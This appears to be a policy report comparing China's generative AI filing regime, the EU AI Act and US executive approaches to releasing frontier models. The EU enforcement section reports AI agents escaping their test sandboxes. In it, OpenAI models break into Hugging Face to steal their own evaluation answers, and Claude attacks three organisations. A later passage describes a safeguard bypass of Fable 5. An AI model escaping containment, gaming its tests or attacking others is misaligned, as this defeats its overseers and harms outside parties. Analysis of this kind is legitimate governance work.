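# China's generative AI Interim Measures compared with the EU AI Act and US approaches

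## China's Interim Measures and how a service is filed before release

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's main rules for chatbots, image generators and other AI systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could sway public opinion must assess the service's safety and file the service with the state, and in practice officials test the model before release. The European Union's AI Act instead sorts uses of AI by risk and puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The US government has relied on voluntary commitments, executive orders and, since June 2026, a nominally voluntary preview of the strongest models.

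All three governments must deal with frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. People in AI policy have long argued about whether a developer should need the state's permission to release one.

Requiring permission is the strictest of four arrangements. A voluntary commitment is a promise the company makes without being legally required to, for example to test a model for dangerous abilities. Under a duty of notification, the company must tell the state what it is doing and may then carry on. Under registration, the company must be on an official state list, and an official who receives a complete form must add it. Under licensing, the company must get permission before the activity is lawful, and the state can refuse. These distinctions blur in practice, because an official who never accepts a form can hold up a product as effectively as one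 who refuses a licence.

Regardless of their labels, the rules can be compared by what triggers the duty, who tests the model and for what, whether the state can refuse release, and what happens afterwards.

Suppose a company has used 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a chatbot (its training compute). The chatbot is very good at finding flaws in software, and it answers frankly on political subjects that the Chinese state bans. The company plans to offer it first as an online service and, some months later, as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run.

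### The text of the Measures

The Measures are short, at 24 articles, and apply only to services offered to the public. In AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English translation in an archive of AI laws, Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, and Article 22 includes services provided through a programming interface (API). Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt, so a developer can run a model in-house for years, however capable it is, with no duty under the Measures. The Measures also cover foreign services, and Article 20 has the CAC notify other agencies to take technical measures against those that do not comply.

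Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false and harmful. It also requires providers to guard against discrimination and respect intellectual property and privacy. Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources and, generally, consent from people whose personal information it includes. Providers must also take "effective measures" to make the data truer, more accurate and more diverse.

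Article 17, a single sentence, requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an earlier set of rules for recommendation algorithms. Neither phrase has a definition. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that in practice the filing duty applies to all public-facing AI services. The duty therefore depends on whether a service is open to the public, not on the model's size or abilities.

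Article 21 mostly leaves penalties to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, officials may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service.

The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final Measures. It would have required providers to ensure that training data and generated content were "true and accurate", which Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final text calls for efforts to improve training data instead of guaranteed accuracy. The drafters also removed a rule that gave providers three months to stop a model from repeating illegal content, a ban on profiling users based on what they type, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the power to terminate a service. Providers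 can still be fined under the statutes that Article 21 cites. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two versions and traced several of the changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime.

### From the first form to the filing number

Filing, or *beian*, has long been part of Chinese administration. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan describes filing systems for construction projects, books and even the colour of cars. Most ask for basic information and exist only to give the government a record. The algorithm register began with a similar purpose. The rules on recommendation algorithms give a provider ten working days after starting its service to file, so they formally allow it to launch first.

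For generative AI the CAC then added a second procedure, commonly called large-model filing, that the Measures do not mention. The pseudonymous Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced it together from official documents and from interviews between April and June 2024 with lawyers who had taken companies through it. An undated guide for local firms, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out much the same sequence:

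1. The company files its algorithm online. Officials first verify the company, which then submits a letter of commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Bit Wise's sources regard this stage as largely a formality.
2. For the large-model filing, the company reports to the CAC's provincial office, collects a form and carries out its own safety assessment.
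3. It hands in the completed form with the assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its moderation filters switched on and one without them.
4. Provincial officials review the papers and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, they tell the company what to change, in the documents or in the model itself, and it submits again.
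5. The provincial office sends the file up to the national CAC, which reviews the papers a second time and does a technical review of its own. A company that fails here has to start the filing afresh.
6. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

Step 4 can repeat several times. Lawyers told Bit Wise that models were fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples, repeatedly until the CAC was satisfied with their behaviour. Some said the CAC outsources the testing to agencies. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests or only forward the documents, and this may vary by province. No outsider knows exactly what the testers ask, but everyone interviewed expected content control to be the top priority.

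Applications that only call a model already on the list go through a simpler process called registration (*dengji*). The company registers with the local CAC office and, according to the Guangzhou government, doesn't need a security assessment report. It receives a launch number instead of a filing number.

Government oversight continues after release. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Under Article 19, it must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Pi and colleagues note that providers must report changes to the filed information within ten working days. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers, similar to its dealings with ordinary online platforms.

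### The pass marks

Technical standards define what counts as safe enough. The current one, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so a company does not break the law just by missing one of its numerical thresholds, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

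The standard lists 31 risks under five headings. Eight are violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information. The standard's numbers apply to these risks, and appear partly in the main text and partly in an appendix of reference methods.

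| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Main text |
| Filtered training data, manual check | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Filtered training data, software check | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
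| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable | Mark in main text, sample in appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused | Appendix |

The tests are harder than they look because the 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A company also cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, because the questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs.

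The tests are less strict in another respect, because the company writes the question bank itself. It must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under the first two headings and at least 20 for each of the rest. Those minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remainder. Its own score is therefore weaker evidence than what officials find with their test accounts.

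The main thresholds have hardly changed since October 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, a draft from that month already limited objectionable content to 4% of each training dataset and called for over 90% acceptable answers on sensitive prompts. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned that draft into a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and the 2025 standard builds on it. In a Tsinghua University policy brief, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia pointed out that TC260-003 was not compulsory and that its effect would depend on how regulators and companies used it.

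### A filing or a licence?

Scholars differ on whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, described an easing that began in late 2023. She reported lawyers' observations that many firms no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, held that regulators treated filing "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

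The later evidence favours Sheehan. In the lawyers' accounts from 2024, officials test models before launch and block those that fall short. The Guangzhou guide makes technical review and resubmission part of an official procedure. Pi and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe the system as pre-market approval, in which a company that does not complete the process may be unable to launch or may have to take its service down. They also report that some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list an app. Zhang's lawyers could still have been right about their own clients. Bit Wise found the procedure so loosely formalised that a company's experience might differ from another's, or from its own three months earlier.

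Chinese law, however, does not let the CAC call the filing a licence. Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, only national legislation, the State Council (China's cabinet) and, within limits, local legislatures and provincial governments can create one. Article 17 bars other documents from doing so, and the Interim Measures are only rules that ministries and similar bodies issued together. Consistent with this, Article 23 of the Measures requires a permit only where "laws and administrative regulations" already do. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, describes much dispute over the legal character of even the simpler algorithm filing and proposes that the law treat it as an act of record.

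The CAC's filing process is therefore a licence in practice, though not in law, and this puts companies at a disadvantage. An applicant for a formal licence has a right to a decision by a deadline, to written reasons for a refusal and to challenge it. It is far from clear that a company stuck between rounds of fine-tuning has any of these rights.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the unsuccessful ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The technology news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

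The number of accepted filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives the CAC's figure of 190 by August 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* has 302 by the end of that year, along with 105 registrations of applications that use a filed model. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the totals at 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. In September and October alone, the CAC accepted 133 filings, about 66 a month compared with 20 a month in 2024, and local offices completed 224 registrations. A much larger figure in circulation, 5,822 as of November 2025, counts entries in the older algorithm register.

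Officials clear 66 services a month, each with two rounds of review, so they cannot be examining many of them at length. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models.

### The example model in China

The duty to file arises when the company decides to open the hypothetical chatbot to the Chinese public. It doesn't depend on the model's 5 × 10^25 training operations, so a model a thousand times smaller would require the same forms.

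The company draws 1,000 questions from its bank and finds 130 of the answers unacceptable, nearly all of them on banned political subjects. Its score is 87%, below the pass mark of 90%. A filter between the model and the user would not raise the score, because the standard counts raw output. The company therefore retrains the model to avoid politics, which cuts the unacceptable answers to 60 and raises the score to 94%. But the model now refuses 40 of the 300 questions that it should answer, and the limit is 15. After another round of training, it gives acceptable answers on Chinese history and refuses the questions it is supposed to refuse. The provincial testers have no further objections, the national CAC agrees, and the service receives its filing number.

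None of these steps measures the chatbot's skill at finding flaws in software, which is not among the 31 listed risks. An examiner could treat working attack code as a danger to national security or as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", and the company must write at least 50 questions under each of those headings. But the standard doesn't specify what the questions should be about, so a company could write them all on other topics. Even a question about attack code would show only whether the chatbot provides something illegal when a user asks for it. The standard contains no test of how hard a target the model could break into if given tools and several days. An official might still run one with the test accounts, but the published rules don't require it.

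It is less clear how the Measures apply to the release of the weights some months later. The filing requirement covers services offered to the public, and no article addresses publishing a model's parameters. A Chinese firm that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded weights becomes a provider and must make its own filing. The 2025 standard also requires providers of models that run on a user's own device to keep updating keyword lists and security settings, but this rule is written for providers who still supply the software. Someone who runs the weights privately does not have to file, and with some further training can restore the frank political answers that the company took two rounds to remove.

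## The EU AI Act: risk tiers and duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) keeps its risk tiers for uses of AI separate from its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Legislators added the duties for models late. In *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write that the law began in 2021 as product-safety legislation, took on a fundamental-rights agenda from the European Parliament, and changed again after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A chatbot has no single use that would determine its risk tier, so legislators wrote separate rules for the models behind chatbots.

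### Four tiers of use

The Act bans companies from selling or using AI that manipulates people, exploits their vulnerabilities or unfairly scores them in ways that threaten their rights. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These two newer bans are about as close as the Act comes to regulating a system by its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies both even to a system that its maker never intended for such material, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not installed reasonable safeguards.

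Some high-risk systems are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of those products (Annex I). The others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit and policing.

Most chatbots and image generators are subject only to transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, deepfakes have had to be labelled, and AI-generated content has had to carry a machine-readable mark. The Act places almost no duties on anything else, such as spam filters.

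Before selling software for ranking job applicants, which is an Annex III use, a company must set up a risk-management process, check its training data, write technical documentation and design the software so that a person can oversee it. It must then check the system against those requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. For this kind of software, the company does the assessment itself, and no official has to examine the software before it goes on sale. If the system passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, enters the system in an EU database and starts selling.

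Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Their makers can do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards. A medical device or other Annex I product follows the procedure in its own product law, which often involves a notified body. A notified body can refuse to issue a certificate, and a product that requires the certificate cannot lawfully go on sale without it. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to licensing, and it does not apply to ordinary chatbots.

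The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

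### Duties on the makers of models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. *Article 53*, in the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the provider to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to comply with the law. It needs a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of its training data. The summary does not have to meet a pass mark, whereas the samples of training data in a Chinese filing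 do.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Chun and colleagues report that the 10^25 figure was a compromise between camps that wanted 10^24 and 10^26. The Commission is reviewing the figure.

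A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks start earlier if it becomes known that the model will meet the condition. A company that has budgeted for a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run begins. The provider can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to be based on the model's capabilities.

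Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

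### What the AI Office receives before release

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts supplied the detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which the Commission and the member states accept as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign the code must show compliance by other means.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to writing two main documents. The first is a framework that sets out how the company will test for systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. The company sends this to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it. The second is a report on each model, with its evaluation results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company should send the report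 to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

So the AI Office might not see the evidence until the company releases the model to the public. The company can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report or reply to it.

The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have now signed.

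### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Article 93 of the Act also lets it "request" that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores the request, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

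The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural protections of EU product law, which include reasons for a decision and, normally, a chance to be heard before it is made. Providers can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. A company whose filing is held up in China has no comparable guarantee.

The Commission first used its new powers to request information from developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, without naming them. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) that had left their test environments during the summer. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models had exploited an unknown software flaw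 to reach the internet and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

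The Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting whether the Act reaches such cases. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

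The Commission has a reasonable case, though not an easy one. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and it would have much less effect if the exclusion covered all development. The exclusion also ends when a model goes on the market. One of the OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol, and if OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exclusion would not obviously cover further tests of it.

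The Act is harder to apply to a model that no one outside the company has used. According to a memorandum in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the Act can apply once a company puts an AI system to work internally, even if it never sells the system. But the escaped agents were under evaluation, which is closer to the testing that Article 2(8) excludes. If the lawyers are right, the Act, like the Chinese Measures, doesn't cover some of the most dangerous tests of a new model.

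### How this differs from Chinese filing

China's filing duty applies when the public can use a service, whereas the heaviest EU duties depend on a model's capability, with training compute used as a proxy. A company can therefore have to notify the EU months before anyone outside the company uses its model. A small public chatbot may need little more in the EU than a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

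Unlike Chinese officials, the AI Office does not routinely test models before launch. It relies at first on information from the company and can test the model itself later. The EU and China also focus on different risks. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also includes threats to fundamental rights, so the EU does consider what a model says, but the list contains nothing like China's political red lines.

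The EU does not approve general-purpose models before release, so its regime is closer to notification than to licensing. The Commission has strong powers to intervene after release, but how strong they are in practice is still unknown because it has so far publicly confirmed only requests for information.

### The example model in the EU

The company trained its chatbot model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold for systemic risk. If training ran at a steady pace for 100 days, it passed the threshold on day 20. But the company planned the whole run in advance, so its two-week deadline to notify the European Commission probably started running before day 1. The company could contest the classification, though a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is unlikely to qualify for an exception.

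The Act does not require the company to train out the model's frank political answers, and no test measures them. The safety work focuses mainly on the model's skill with software flaws, which a Chinese filing could miss. Suppose testers give the model tools and several days, and it breaks into 12 of 40 practice networks. The company decides that this exceeds the risk it is willing to accept, so it trains the model to refuse requests for working attacks, monitors accounts for suspicious use and limits the full abilities to vetted security firms. With these safeguards, the testers get into only one network, and the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. It sends its report to the AI Office and launches the model the same day.

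If the AI Office disagreed with that judgement, it could run its own evaluation. If it found serious grounds for concern, it could ask the company to strengthen its safeguards or close the service. This can work while the model runs on the company's servers, where the company can change it or switch it off within hours.

Releasing the weights some months later changes this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines clarify which actions place a model on the market, and offering it for download is one of them. The exemption from documentation duties for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, so the company keeps all its duties. It also has to assess the risk again, because it cannot monitor people who run the model on their own machines or limit the full abilities to vetted firms, and a user with modest resources can train away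 the refusals.

That user would probably owe no duties as a provider of the model, because removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute that would trigger them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, here about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

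An honest assessment might therefore lead the company not to publish the weights. If it publishes them anyway, the Commission can fine it and make it take down the download page, but cannot recall copies people have already made.

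## The United States: from voluntary commitments to government preview of new models

Congress has never passed a law on the release of frontier models, so presidents have relied on companies' promises, executive orders and older statutes written for other purposes. A new president can undo much of this in a day, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

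### Promises and reports, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies promised to test new models before release, using their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

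The commitments set no pass mark for the tests and gave no official the power to act against a company that skipped them. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but it would have trouble proving that a company had broken such a loosely worded promise.

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some of this compulsory. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Companies didn't have to reach any particular score on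 the safety tests or wait for a reply before releasing a model.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The same threshold would now miss many leading models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this count includes the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

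In remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25, the figure the EU uses. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

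Two state laws still use the 10^26 threshold for training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on developers that have trained a model using more compute than that and have annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's approval before release.

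### The text of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and on 2 June President Trump signed an order on such models. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention training compute.

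Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, so a partner might be a bank or an electricity company that uses the model to find flaws in its own software. The order sets no waiting period between the release to partners and the public release.

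Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that the order "bars" such a requirement, which is a stronger claim than the text supports. Officials can't cite section 3 as authority to require a licence, but Congress could still require one by statute. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. It also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government for breaking section 3(c).

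### Summer 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted version. The cutoff applied to foreign nationals inside the US and to those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

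The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it should have refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government had helped test the safeguards before launch. It never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

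Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter lifting the controls, the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council points out that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other companies learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

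While Fable 5 was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to launch the model to everyone, but on 26 June it instead offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In a statement quoted by The National (2026), the company called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

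The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

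Later that month, CNBC reported that officials were also taking over the choice of early users, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites an unnamed person who said that future rollouts would require explicit government approval of the partners. That requirement would go further than the text of the order, under which developers and the government choose partners together. The White House again said that it doesn't approve releases.

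Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework itself isn't classified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked officials to release it. They argued that secrecy helps the largest labs, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and it doesn't appear to have come out since.

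### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the US now has licensing in all but name because the government sets the standards for the strongest models and decides who gets them early and when the public does. None of these steps would amount to a licence on its own. But the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a company's best product off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Conner argues that a developer can hardly treat the government's requests as optional after that.

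Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Conner objects to a president doing this in secret without explicit authority from Congress. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". With secret rules, it could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or demand changes to a model's political answers, without the public finding out. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

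Some on the right agree with the diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and says that nobody, including the administration, knows how to get a licence. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

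The first argument against calling it licensing is that a company can legally release a model without permission, and officials cannot impose a general licensing requirement without a statute. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, even criticises the order as too weak because it sets up the framework for a regulatory regime without making it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, is more worried about what officials can do without a mandatory regime, because the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

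The events of June also only partly fit a licensing system. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the Commerce Department intervened, so the intervention was a recall. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because according to Axios, the company was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the Fable order.

Conner's description fits the release of GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI was ready to launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched after officials had done more testing. The White House is right that the law required no permission, but that doesn't show how much choice OpenAI had. Still, this is one release by one company, and the evidence for a standing approval system comes mostly from unnamed people. The document that could confirm it is unpublished. The evidence that China's filing system works as a licence is much better, because lawyers have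 described the procedure in detail and more than a thousand services have completed it.

### How this differs from Chinese filing

A Chinese company has to file when it offers a service to the public, however small the model. Biden's order instead covered models based on the compute used to train them, and Trump's covers them based on their score on a secret test of hacking ability. Because that test is secret, an American developer has to ask the government how its model will do, while a Chinese company can make a rough estimate by reading the national standard.

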